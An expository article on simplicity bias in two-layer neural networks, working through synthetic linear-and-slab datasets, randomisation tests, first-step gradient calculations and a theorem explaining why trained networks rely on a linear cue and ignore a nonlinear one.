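# Why two-layer networks use a linear cue and ignore a nonlinear one

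## What are the data, the network and the test for an ignored cue?

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the right answer, even when other patterns predict it equally well or better. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the task of telling white swans from bears. Colour alone classifies most photographs correctly but fails on polar bears. Shape classifies nearly all the photographs correctly but needs a more complicated boundary. A network that has learned to use colour may never use shape.

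Even networks with a single hidden layer, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically, can ignore a nonlinear cue. When such a network is trained on data with a linear cue, which separates the classes with a straight boundary, and a nonlinear cue, which needs a bent one, its output often depends only on the linear cue. Three possible explanations are easy to confuse. The network might be unable to represent the nonlinear cue. It might learn the linear cue first and then have too little error left to learn the nonlinear one. Or training might, in the long run, approach a solution that uses only the linear cue, regardless of what happened at the start. Distinguishing these explanations requires exact definitions and data simple enough to analyse by hand.

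### The network and its training

A two-layer network, which many papers call a one-hidden-layer network, computes

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The input x is a list of d numbers. Each hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of them with its hidden weights wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ and applies a fixed function φ to the result. The network's output f(x) is the sum of the units' values, each multiplied by its output weight aⱼ. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class, +1 or −1, and f(x) itself is called the logit. The usual φ is the ReLU, max(z, 0). The Leaky ReLU, max(z, αz) with α between 0 and 1, multiplies negative values by α instead of setting them to zero. Both functions have a kink at zero, and without it the network would be a linear function of x.

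Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs f(x) fit the labels y = ±1. The two losses used here are the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), and the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))). The product y f(x) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. Once y f(x) reaches 1, the hinge loss is zero and that example no longer changes the weights. The logistic loss never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it by making the weights larger. Gradient descent changes all the parameters in small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, often using a random batch of examples for each step. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which is easier to analyze mathematically.

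How far the hidden weights travel depends on the scale of the starting weights and of the output. In the lazy regime they barely move. Their tiny changes still add up to a large change in the output, and the network behaves like its linearisation around the starting parameters θ₀,

f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

which is how *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) describes the regime. Such a network acts as a fixed kernel method: it fits the labels using a measure of similarity between inputs, ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀), that training does not alter. This measure is the neural tangent kernel. In the rich regime the hidden weights move far from their starting values and adapt to the data.

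In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) reproduce an experiment that shows the contrast. They trained a network of 200 ReLU units on two-dimensional inputs to imitate a network of three units, and varied only a factor that multiplies the output. With a factor of 0.1, the hidden weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. With a factor of 30, they hardly moved, though the loss still fell. When the factor is small, the weights must change more to fit the labels.

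The theorems on simplicity bias concern different networks, and the differences matter. Shah and colleagues analyse ReLU units without biases under the hinge loss, and train only the hidden weights. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, also leave out the biases but use the Leaky ReLU, the logistic loss and gradient flow. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, keep the biases and let the number of ReLU units go to infinity. They work mostly in the rich regime, where they draw each unit's starting hidden weights and bias from a unit sphere and divide the output by the number of units.

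### Data built from blocks

Nobody can say exactly what the cues in photographs are or how complicated each one is, so Shah and colleagues built data in which every input coordinate is a separate cue of known form. They draw the coordinates independently of one another given the label, and use three kinds of one-dimensional block.

In a linear block, positive examples lie uniformly between 0.1 and 1 and negative examples between −1 and −0.1. One threshold at zero separates them. A noisy linear block keeps this pattern for a fraction 1 − p of the examples and scatters the remaining fraction p uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever their label. A threshold gets half of the scattered examples right by luck, so its best accuracy is 1 − p/2, or 95% at the usual p = 0.1. (The sampling formula in the paper's appendix has p and 1 − p the other way round, which does not fit that accuracy.)

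In a k-slab block, the two classes occupy k alternating intervals. For k = 3, negatives lie between about −0.27 and 0.27, and positives lie on both sides, from −1 to about −0.47 and from about 0.47 to 1, so no single threshold separates the classes. Neighbouring slabs are 0.2 apart for every k, the same as the gap between the classes in the linear block, so the linear cue has no advantage from wider spacing. For k = 5 and k = 7, the outermost slabs hold fewer examples, in proportions that give both classes the same variance.

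The measure of simplicity is the smallest number of linear pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy on the block alone. A linear block needs one piece and a k-slab needs k − 1. A noisy linear block also needs only one, because one piece still reaches the best possible accuracy, even if that is below 100%. The number of pieces doesn't measure how hard the boundary is to learn by gradient descent. For large k it can be very hard, since gradient-based methods are known to fail on periodic patterns of this kind. Shah and colleagues used small k, which networks learn quickly, so that if a network ignored a slab, the reason would not simply be that it couldn't learn it.

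The datasets combine the blocks and usually have 50 coordinates. A random rotation then turns each cue from a single coordinate into a direction in the input.

| Dataset | Simplest cue | Other coordinates | Pieces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-k | one linear block | k-slabs | 1 against k − 1 |
| Noisy LMS-k | one noisy linear block | k-slabs | 1 against k − 1 |
| MS-(5,7) | one 5-slab | 7-slabs | 4 against 6 |
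| LSN | one linear coordinate, values ±1 | one 3-slab, values −1, 0, 1; the rest Gaussian noise | 1 against 2 |

In LMS-k, every cue predicts the label perfectly, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one. In the noisy version, the linear cue is simpler but less accurate, reaching at most 95% while any slab reaches 100%. MS-(5,7) has no linear cue, so it tests whether networks favour the simpler of two nonlinear cues.

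### Two solutions to LSN

LSN (linear, slab, noise) shrinks each block to a single point, which makes it possible to prove theorems. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate is x₁ = y. The second, x₂, is 0 for negatives and randomly +1 or −1 for positives. The other coordinates are standard Gaussian noise, independent of the label. In the first two coordinates, the data are three points: positives at (1, 1) and (1, −1), and negatives at (−1, 0).

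Two ReLU units solve the task by the linear cue:

φ(x₁) − φ(−x₁) = x₁.

The output is 1 on every positive and −1 on every negative. Four units solve it by the slab cue:

φ(x₂) + φ(−x₂) − ½φ(x₁) − ½φ(−x₁) = |x₂| − |x₁|/2.

For positives this is 1 − ½ = ½, and for negatives 0 − ½ = −½.

The second formula uses x₁ only through |x₁|, which is 1 for every example and so gives no information about the label. The |x₁| term replaces the constant that a network without biases lacks. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) proves that a ReLU network without biases is positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Its output at the origin must therefore be zero. A bias-free function of x₂ alone would give 0 at x₂ = 0, where the negative examples are, and could not classify them. With biases, |x₂| − ½ classifies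 the examples without using x₁.

Both solutions also work with Leaky ReLU units after rescaling, because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + α)z and φ(z) + φ(−z) = (1 − α)|z|. They still work when the output weights are fixed at equal magnitude, as in the theorem of Shah and colleagues, because φ(cz) = cφ(z) for positive c, so any positive factor can move from a unit's output weight into its hidden weights. A handful of units can therefore represent either cue, so if a trained network with hundreds of units ignores the slab, a lack of capacity cannot be the reason.

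The two solutions differ in their margin, a word with two meanings in this literature. The input margin is the distance from a data point to the decision boundary, and a dataset's input margin is the smallest such distance. The linear solution's boundary, the line x₁ = 0, is at distance 1 from all three points. The slab solution's boundary, the pair of lines x₂ = ±x₁/2, is only about 0.45 from each. A network with biases can achieve a larger input margin than either by using both cues. Its bent boundary, 4x₁ + 2|x₂| = 1, is about 1.12 from every point. No boundary can do better, because this is half the distance between a positive and a negative point.

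The normalised margin is based on outputs instead of distances. Doubling every parameter of a two-layer network multiplies its output by four without moving the boundary, so a large output means little by itself. Lyu and colleagues therefore divide the smallest value of y f(x) on the data by the squared norm of the parameters, which is the sum of the squares of all weights (for networks of other depths the power changes). The linear solution has outputs of size 1 and four weights of size 1, so its normalised margin is 1/4. The slab solution has outputs of size ½. A unit that contributes c·φ(z) has the smallest sum of squared weights, 2c, when its hidden and output weights are both √c. The four units therefore have a squared norm of 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the normalised margin is 1/12, a third of the linear solution's.

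### Testing which cue a network uses

Both solutions classify the LSN data with 100% accuracy, so accuracy cannot distinguish them. Shah and colleagues therefore test what happens when a set S of coordinates is no longer related to the label. For each example, they replace the values on S with those of another example drawn independently, and keep the label and all other coordinates unchanged. The new values on S are still typical of the data, but they are independent of the label y. The S-randomised accuracy is the share of examples that the network still classifies correctly.

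The randomised AUC uses the same altered data. The examples are ranked by the network's output, and a cut-off moves down the ranking. At each cut-off, precision is the share of examples above it that are positive, and recall is the share of all positives that lie above it. The AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. It is 1 when all the positives rank first, and about 0.5 when the ranking is unrelated to the label and half the examples are positive.

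If a network relies only on S, randomising S lowers its accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and shuffles its outputs between the classes. Randomising everything outside S leaves its accuracy, AUC and outputs unchanged.

The linear solution outputs x₁. When x₁ comes from another example, it is +1 or −1 with equal chance whatever the label, so the output is right half the time. Randomising x₂ and the noise changes nothing, because they do not enter the formula. In the slab solution, randomising x₁ does not change the output, because x₁ is still +1 or −1 and |x₁| is still 1. A random x₂ is zero half the time for both classes, so accuracy falls to 50%.

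A function that uses both cues shows why accuracy alone is not enough. The sum of the two solutions, x₁ + |x₂| − |x₁|/2, outputs 3/2 for positives and −3/2 for negatives. After randomising x₂, positives give 3/2 or 1/2 and negatives give −3/2 or −1/2, so every prediction is still right. After randomising x₁, positives give 3/2 or −1/2 and negatives give 1/2 or −3/2, so half the predictions are wrong. The linear solution has the same two accuracies, even though it doesn't use the slab and this function does. The AUC after randomising x₁ does distinguish the two functions, as do the outputs after randomising x₂.

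| Function | After randomising x₁ | After randomising x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear solution | accuracy 50%, AUC 0.5, outputs shuffled | accuracy 100%, AUC 1, outputs unchanged |
| Slab solution | accuracy 100%, AUC 1, outputs unchanged | accuracy 50%, AUC 0.5, outputs shuffled |
| Sum of the two | accuracy 50%, AUC about 0.8, outputs changed | accuracy 100%, AUC 1, outputs changed |

The test is a case of a more general one from *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, in which Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) define a model's reliance on an input as its expected loss after such a swap divided by its expected loss before. They stress that equally accurate models can rely on quite different inputs, and the two LSN solutions are a clear example. Using accuracy here avoids dividing by zero, since the hinge loss of a network that fits the data perfectly can be zero. Morwani and colleagues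 extend the swap from chosen coordinates to any small subspace of the input.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, object that unrestricted swaps produce extrapolation errors, because they evaluate a model on combinations of inputs unlike any in the data. The objection applies to LSN, because half of the swaps produce points such as (1, 0) or (−1, 1), where the cues disagree and there are no training examples. But a stricter test that swapped x₂ only between examples with the same x₁ would find no reliance on the slab in either solution, since the two cues always agree in the data. Only points where the cues disagree can distinguish a network that uses x₁ from one that uses x₂. A randomised accuracy of 50% therefore describes what the network does when the cues disagree, a case for which its training data gave no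 right answer.

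## How completely do trained networks ignore the nonlinear cue?

Shah and colleagues trained networks on data in which a linear cue and dozens of slab cues each predicted the label perfectly. The networks classified by the linear cue alone, and the slabs had no measurable effect on the output. This held for narrow and wide networks, several architectures and three optimisers. It also held when the linear cue was less accurate than the slabs, so the networks made errors on new examples that they would have avoided by using any one of the slabs.

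### When every cue is perfect

For LMS-5, Shah and colleagues drew 50,000 training examples. The data had 50 rotated dimensions, with one linear cue and 49 5-slabs. They trained the networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on random batches, using 256 examples per batch. They stopped training when the loss fell below 0.01 or after 500 passes over the data.

For two-layer networks with 2,000 hidden units, they compared datasets with 49 and with 249 of the more complex cues:

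| Dataset | Number of more complex cues | AUC, simplest cue randomised | AUC, all other cues randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMS-5 | 49 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| LMS-5 | 249 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 49 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| MS-(5,7) | 249 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The AUC of 0.50 is the more telling number. On LSN, the function that added the linear and slab solutions together still had an AUC of about 0.8 after the same swap, because the slab went on helping to rank the examples. Here 249 slabs together give no such help. The outputs agree with this. In a network with 100 hidden units, the outputs on positive examples had the same distribution before and after all the slabs were swapped for those of other examples. If the slabs had contributed anything, the swap should have pulled some of these outputs towards zero. (The caption of the paper's figure exchanges the two kinds of swap, but its text and its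 AUCs agree with each other.)

On MS-(5,7), even the simplest cue is a slab, so the network has to bend its boundary several times to classify the data. It does this and still ignores every 7-slab. The preference for simpler cues therefore extends beyond linear ones, and an explanation that works only for linear cues is incomplete.

Shah and colleagues then varied the architecture and training. Convolutional and recurrent networks gave AUCs within 0.01 of the same values. So did networks with two hidden layers, whether they used ReLU, Leaky ReLU or two other activation functions, and whether they were trained with SGD or with Adam or RMSProp, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Penalising large weights made no difference, and neither did dropout, which switches off random units during training.

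The network still ignored the slab in the smallest dataset, where the input had only two coordinates, one linear and one 7-slab, so the slab was not simply lost among dozens of other coordinates. Multiplying the starting weights by factors between 0.1 and 10 also left the AUCs unchanged, so the effect does not seem to need one particular starting scale. Larger starting weights push a network towards the lazy regime, but the AUCs don't measure how far the hidden weights moved, so they don't show which regime each network was in.

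### The same networks can learn the slabs

The linear cue's presence keeps the networks from using the slabs. When Shah and colleagues removed the linear cue and trained again with the same number of examples, the networks used the slabs and reached 100% accuracy. They therefore had enough capacity and enough data to learn the slabs.

The control does not show how the linear cue does this. On LMS-5, the linear cue alone can bring the loss down to the stopping point. With the logistic loss, for example, an average of 0.01 requires outputs with a typical size of only about 4.6. Training then ends, even if the slabs would have started to matter later. The result therefore fits two explanations equally well. The network may learn the linear cue first and have little error left, or long training may lead to a linear solution.

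Shah and colleagues also trained a network on 7-slabs alone until it classified them perfectly. They then took a slab that this network did not use, replaced it with a linear cue, and continued training. When training started from the slab network's own weights, the network began to rely somewhat on the linear cue as well, even though it could already classify the data without it. They suggest this happened because a small loss remained at the start. When they instead started from a mix of those weights and random ones, at least half random, the network ended up using only the linear cue. So training can end in a network that uses slabs, at least within the time they allowed, but it did not do so from random weights.

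### When the linear cue is less accurate

Noisy LMS-7 is a harder test because the linear cue classifies only 95% of examples correctly, while any one of the 49 slabs can classify them all. In about 4,000 of the 40,000 training examples, the linear coordinate falls in a band around zero where it is unrelated to the label. A threshold on that coordinate therefore makes about 2,000 errors, which the network could correct by learning any one slab.

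The networks corrected most of these errors on the training data without learning a slab. All values in the table are percentages, each with a reported spread of at most 0.3 points.

| Hidden layers and width | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Test accuracy, slabs randomised | Test accuracy, linear cue randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 100 units | 98.4 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 49.8 |
| 1 layer, 200 units | 99.8 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 49.8 |
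| 1 layer, 300 units | 99.5 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 49.7 |
| 2 layers, 100 units each | 99.9 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 49.8 |
| 2 layers, 200 units each | 99.7 | 94.6 | 94.5 | 49.7 |
| 2 layers, 300 units each | 99.8 | 94.7 | 94.6 | 49.8 |

The networks fit the noisy training examples by memorising them one by one, which does not help on new examples. A network with one hidden layer of 200 units gets 99.8% of the 40,000 training examples right. It makes about 80 errors, whereas a threshold would make 2,000. On new examples its accuracy is 94.9%. Nine tenths of the new examples lie outside the band, and if the network gets all of those right, it gets only about 49% of the examples inside the band right, which is no better than guessing.

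Test accuracy is sensitive to even a weak contribution from a slab. The linear coordinate is close to zero inside the band, so a weak contribution could decide the sign of the output, which would raise test accuracy above 95%. Test accuracy never exceeds 95%. A very weak slab contribution could still be there if the memorised fit outweighed it, but it would make no practical difference.

The network must have used the slab coordinates to memorise the training examples. The labels inside the band are random, so when the examples are sorted by the linear coordinate, the label changes about 2,000 times from one example to the next. A two-layer ReLU network with 300 units that depended on this coordinate alone would have at most 300 kinks, so its output could change sign at most 301 times, too few to come close to 99.5% training accuracy. The only other coordinates are the 49 slabs, so the network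 must have used their values to tell individual training examples apart, even though it ignored the rule that connects each slab to the label. The randomised accuracies don't show this because Shah and colleagues measured them on test examples.

Poor training settings probably don't explain why the networks ignore the nonlinear cue. For each network, the experiments tested 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Training ran for up to 10 million updates, and the combination with the best accuracy on separate validation data was chosen. With one of these combinations, the same networks learned the slabs to almost 100% accuracy when the linear cue was absent. When it was present, no combination did much better than a threshold on the linear cue.

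Stronger weight decay did not help either. It stopped the networks from memorising, and both training and test accuracy then stayed at 95% even after 10 million updates. The networks still did not learn the slabs, even though memorising had not removed the remaining errors. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the "learns it first" explanation, in which a network ignores the slabs only because the linear cue leaves no error to correct. Shah and colleagues note, however, that even an extensive failed search doesn't prove that no variant of SGD could succeed.

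### Small changes that defeat the network

If a network depends on one coordinate, changing that coordinate should easily make it misclassify inputs. Shah and colleagues tested this with universal adversarial perturbations, which are small vectors that each make a network misclassify many inputs when the same vector is added to all of them. The linear coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the perturbations' permitted length on LMS-5, and the 5-slab accounted for 99.9% on MS-(5,7).

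A fixed perturbation works against the linear cue because negative examples have a linear coordinate between −1 and −0.1, so adding slightly more than 1 moves all of them to the positive side. The positive examples stay on that side, and accuracy falls to 50%. A fixed vector can defeat a slab cue too. In a 5-slab the intervals repeat every 0.44, so adding 0.44 moves every interval except the last onto its neighbour, which belongs to the other class. If the LMS-5 networks had relied on the 5-slabs, the perturbations could have exploited them. Instead, the perturbations barely changed the slab coordinates. This is further evidence that the slabs don't matter to the output, and it comes from a search for weaknesses rather than a swap between examples.

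Relying on one cue makes the network much easier to fool. Shah and colleagues compare it with a classifier that averages the linear cue and all the slab cues. To change that classifier's prediction, a perturbation has to alter a number of coordinates proportional to the input's dimension d, and its length has to grow like √d. A perturbation of constant length is enough to change the trained networks' predictions, however many slabs there are. Nearly the same perturbation fools fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, because they all rely on the same cue. Neither adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, nor combining several networks in an ensemble made them use the more complex cues.

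### How far the result extends

The data make the slabs unusually hard to detect. Every slab is symmetric around zero, so its average is the same in both classes. The 5-slabs and 7-slabs also have the same variance in both classes. A nonlinear cue in real data would often differ in average between the classes, which would give a network an initial signal for learning the cue. The experiments also keep k small and fix the strength of the linear cue, though an experiment with images suggests that strength can matter a great deal. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the brightness of one misleading pixel in pictures of digits determined whether SGD or a newer optimiser, Muon, reached higher accuracy.

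The number of examples might also matter. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, which consists of a rule and a list of corrections to it. The list grows with the number of examples, until a more complex rule that needs fewer corrections gives a shorter total. They report that, on a partly synthetic benchmark, networks switch cues in the same order as an ideal learner that always finds the shortest description.

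Noisy LMS-7 looks like a difficult case for this theory. Each example in the band takes one bit to correct, so the linear rule needs about 4,000 bits of corrections for 40,000 examples, while a slab rule needs none. Both rules have to specify one direction in the input, but the slab rule has six thresholds instead of one, which should take far fewer than 4,000 extra bits to describe. By this rough count, an ideal learner would already have switched to a slab rule, but the networks had not. The theory could still be right if slabs take many more bits to describe in terms of what a network can easily learn, but then that extra description length would be most of the explanation. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) varies both the number of examples and the length of training, although its cues are parities (whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even) and not slabs.

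Recent work has mostly changed the data instead of repeating the slab experiments, so the slab findings still appear to rest on the original results. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that use the hard cue in images that combine it with an easy one. The closest test on synthetic data is in *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It replaced the slab with three overlapping Gaussian clusters, a negative one between two positive ones, and kept a second coordinate that separates most of the examples linearly. Gradient descent again produced a straight boundary, while Adam produced a bent one that used both coordinates and had a test accuracy 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher.

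This disagrees with the finding that Adam makes no difference on slab data. The random rotation is one possible reason. Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately, so when the nonlinear cue is a single coordinate, the weights on that coordinate can grow as fast as the weights on the linear one. A random rotation spreads every cue across all the coordinates, which should remove most of this advantage. But the experiments also differ in other ways. For instance, the clusters overlap, so a network that uses only the linear cue makes errors that the second coordinate could correct.

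Even plain gradient descent does not always ignore the nonlinear cue completely. Vasudeva and colleagues also analysed a version in which each cluster shrinks to a point, which gives almost the same three points as LSN but without the noise coordinates. For very wide networks with small starting weights and a loss that simply rewards larger correct outputs, they proved that some hidden units end up pointing towards just one of the two positive points. Their formula gives a share of about 15% of the units for the proportions used in most of their experiments. These units are active on only one positive point, so the other point, which has the opposite slab value, cannot cancel the slab's part of their gradient.

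## Why does the linear cue win the first steps of training?

At the first step of training on LSN, every example that activates a hidden unit changes the unit's weight on the linear cue in the same direction. The examples change its weight on the slab in both directions, and these changes almost cancel. With 100 input coordinates, the linear weight therefore changes about 25 times as much as the slab weight. From the second step on, the slab weight hardly changes, even though most of the loss remains.

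### The gradient on one hidden unit

Take a ReLU unit with output weight v and no bias. Let w₁ be its hidden weight on the linear coordinate, w₂ its hidden weight on the slab coordinate, and s the norm of its weights on the noise coordinates. A weighted sum of independent Gaussians is itself Gaussian, so on an LSN example the unit receives

w·x = w₁y + w₂x₂ + sZ,

where Z is a standard normal variable. The unit is active when this sum is positive.

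At the start of training the network's output is close to zero, so the hinge loss is 1 − y f(x) on every example. A step of gradient descent with step size η then adds η times the following average, called the push here, to the hidden weights:

push = v · E[y x · 1(w·x > 0)].

The last factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't, because an inactive ReLU unit has zero slope.

The linear coordinate x₁ equals the label y, so y x₁ = y² = 1 on every example. The push on w₁ is therefore v times the probability that the unit is active. At the start of training, the noise term dominates the unit's input and is positive half the time, so the unit is active on about half the examples and the push is about v/2.

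For the slab coordinate, y x₂ is 0 on negatives. On positives it is +1 or −1, and each of these cases makes up a quarter of the data. Write G(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and g(z) for its density. Then

push on w₂ = (v/4)·[G((w₁ + w₂)/s) − G((w₁ − w₂)/s)] ≈ (v/2)·(w₂/s)·g(w₁/s).

The two terms would cancel exactly if the unit were active equally often on the two kinds of positive example. A difference remains because w₂ makes the unit slightly more likely to be active when x₂ has the same sign as w₂.

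With 100 coordinates and starting weights of equal spread, s is about ten times a typical w₂, so w₂/s is about 0.1. If w₁/s is also 0.1, the push is 0.50v on the linear weight and 0.02v on the slab weight, so the linear weight gets 25 times the push. In general, this ratio is about √(2π)·s/|w₂|. For a typical unit with d coordinates, that is roughly 2.5√d, or 18 for 50 coordinates and 250 for 10,000. Using the squared or logistic loss instead of the hinge loss multiplies both pushes by the same constant at the start, so the ratio doesn't change.

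This cancellation requires the noise coordinates. Without them, s is zero, and a unit with |w₂| > |w₁| receives a slab push of size v/4 and a linear push of v/4 or 3v/4, depending on the sign of w₁. This explains the single-point units that Vasudeva and colleagues found. But the factor √d cannot fully explain simplicity bias, because Shah and colleagues found that networks ignored a 7-slab even when the input had only two coordinates.

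### The next few steps

The same formulas show what happens after the first step. Suppose a network has k units, half with output weight 1/√k and half with −1/√k. Consider a unit with positive v that starts with w₁ = w₂ = 0.005v and s = 0.05v, and let η be 1. Using the average pushes and ignoring sampling error gives:

| Steps taken | Linear weight w₁ | Slab weight w₂ | Network output on positives |
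|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005v | 0.005v | about 0 |
| 1 | 0.505v | 0.025v | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.005v | 0.025v | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.505v | 0.025v | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.005v | 0.025v | 1.00 |

After one step, w₁ is ten times s, so the label almost completely determines whether a unit is active. A unit with positive v is active on all positives and no negatives, and the contributions to its slab weight from positives with x₂ = 1 and x₂ = −1 cancel exactly. A unit with negative v is active only on negatives, where x₂ is 0. The slab weight therefore receives no further updates in either kind of unit, while the linear weight still receives v/2 at every step.

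In this example, the weight on the slab stops growing because the linear weight has fixed which examples activate each unit. The push toward the slab disappears when the output is 0.25 and three quarters of the hinge loss remains. This complicates the explanation that a network learns the linear cue first and then has too little error left to learn the slab, because the shortage of error comes later. From small starting weights, the units line up with the linear cue while the output is still small. This early alignment also plays a part in the results on symmetric data.

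With infinitely small steps the slab weight changes even less. Dividing its rate of growth by that of the linear weight gives

d(ln w₂) = g(w₁/s) · d(w₁/s).

As w₁/s goes from about 0 to infinity, the right-hand side integrates to 1/2. The slab weight therefore grows by a factor of e^(1/2), or about 1.65, in a unit with positive v, and shrinks to about 0.61 of its starting value in a unit with negative v. Neither factor depends on d or on the size of the starting weights. The fivefold growth in the table comes from taking a first step much larger than s.

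A weaker linear cue gives the slab weight more time to grow. If the cue's values are ±γ instead of ±1, with γ < 1, the linear weight grows more slowly and takes longer to fix which examples activate the unit. By the same calculation, the slab weight grows by a factor of e^(1/(2γ²)) in that time, which is about 7 for γ = 0.5 and about 260 for γ = 0.3. With 100 coordinates, a slab weight that starts at a tenth of s needs to grow tenfold to reach s, which happens at γ ≈ 0.47. The approximation breaks down around there, but a linear cue at about half strength might already be too weak to keep the slab from affecting which examples activate the unit. Shah and colleagues state that their result holds even when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin than the slab. This agrees with the calculation for a fixed γ and a large enough d, because the slab's starting disadvantage grows with √d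 and its growth factor does not.

### The theorem for the whole network

Shah and colleagues prove a result of this kind for all the units at once. Their network has k ReLU units, with output weights fixed at 1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. The other conditions are:

- The number of LSN examples lies between cd² and d^α/c, for some α > 2 and a universal constant c.
- The dimension d exceeds a constant multiple of √k log k.
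- Each hidden weight starts as an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/(dk log⁴ d).
- Training uses mini-batch gradient descent on the hinge loss, with a step size of at least order 1/√(log d) and batches that contain a constant fraction of the data.

After O(1) steps, meaning a number that does not grow with d when the step size is constant, the test error is at most 1/poly(d), where poly(d) stands for some power of d. Every hidden unit j then satisfies

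- linear weight: |w₁ⱼ| = (2/√k)(1 − c/√(log d)) + O(1/(√(dk) log d));
- slab weight: |w₂ⱼ| = O(1/(√(dk) log d));
- norm of the noise weights: O(1/(√k log d)).

With probability at least 1 − 1/poly(d), the linear weight is √d times as large as the slab weight, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier work already guaranteed a low test error because LSN is linearly separable. The new result describes the weights, which shows how the network reaches that error.

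The final linear weight of 2/√k is the size at which the hinge loss stops pushing. Half of the units are active on any given example. Each contributes its output weight times its linear weight, so y f(x) is about

(k/2)·(1/√k)·(2/√k) = 1.

Together the units compute φ(x₁) − φ(−x₁) = x₁, the two-unit linear solution to LSN, with the work divided among k units.

### How the proof works

The proof divides the training data into one fresh batch per step, so the weights at each step are independent of the next batch. The average gradient on that batch is then close to its expected value, and the proof needs about d² examples to keep it close enough. With a step size near 1, random error in the gradient on a batch of n examples moves each noise weight by about |v|/√n per step. Across all the noise coordinates, this adds up to about |v|√(d/n), which is small compared with |v| when n is of order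 d².

The argument then goes step by step, by induction. It assumes that after t steps:

- every example still has y f(x) < 1, so the hinge loss has the same slope on all of them;
- each linear weight is close to tηv/2;
- the slab weights and the norm of the noise weights are below small bounds, which grow by a factor of 1 + η/4 at each step.

Given the expected pushes, the same statements hold after step t + 1. The output on positive examples is close to tη/4, so it reaches 1 after about 4/η steps, when the linear weight is 2v. By then the small bounds have grown by a factor of at most (1 + η/4)^(4/η), which is less than e.

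The proof appears to have a gap at the first step. One lemma bounds the density term g(w₁/s)/s by 1, assuming that the linear weight is already at least of order ηv. This is true from the second step on, but at the start w₁ is tiny and the term is large. By the one-unit formula, the first step alone adds about 0.2ηv/√d to a typical slab weight, which for large d exceeds the theorem's bound on that weight. Correcting the bound seems to change the result only by logarithmic factors, so the ratio of about √d between the two weights should still hold.

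The constants also mean that the theorem applies only when d is extremely large. The main lemma requires d to be at least exp((8cₙ/η)²), where cₙ is greater than 14. For η = 1, the natural logarithm of d must exceed 12,000. The proof uses loose bounds, and the real behaviour probably begins at a much smaller d, but for data with 50 or 100 coordinates the direct calculation is a better guide. Shah and colleagues stress that the theorem covers networks with almost d² units, but the main lemma assumes that k is smaller than about d. This restriction also seems to come from loose bounds.

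The theorem covers training only until the outputs approach 1. With the hinge loss, a few more steps would probably take every training example past 1, and training would stop. With the logistic loss, training continues, and the first few steps do not determine its infinite-time limit. The theorem also does not cover trained output weights, biases, repeated passes over the same examples or a linear cue that makes errors. It therefore cannot explain why networks trained on Noisy LMS-7 still ignored the slabs after millions of updates.

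### Early training is nearly linear on other data too

Networks trained on quite different data also begin with something close to a linear classifier. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can account for. Their measure uses mutual information, the number of bits that one variable gives about another. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the label, then

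μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L).

The first term measures how much information the network's prediction gives about the label. The second measures how much it still gives once the linear prediction is known. If μ equals the first term, the linear classifier accounts for all of the network's success.

They trained networks on handwritten digits, photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset and synthetic data, using plain SGD with small steps. Until a network matched the linear classifier's performance, μ stayed close to I(F; Y). When the task was to separate the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, the linear classifier accounted for 80% of the network's information about the label at the end of this phase. A random classifier with the same performance accounted for 31%. For this task the researchers chose the linear classifier that best matched the network at that point, which biases the 80%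 upward, but the gap between the two figures is large.

The networks then improved further by learning nonlinear structure, while μ stayed at about the linear classifier's level. Learning a linear rule first therefore does not prevent a network from learning a nonlinear one later. In one of the synthetic tasks, the label is the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), where x has 100 Gaussian coordinates and w and w′ are perpendicular. The sine term is nonlinear but odd, so larger values of w′·x still go with positive labels on average. Gradient descent can therefore pick up the direction w′ from the start, which it cannot do with a slab. The linear term w·x also makes errors on its own, so the network can reduce its errors by using the sine term.

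Nakkiran and colleagues left open why learning starts this way. They also pointed out that a network can agree with a linear classifier on most of the data even when its decision boundary is complicated.

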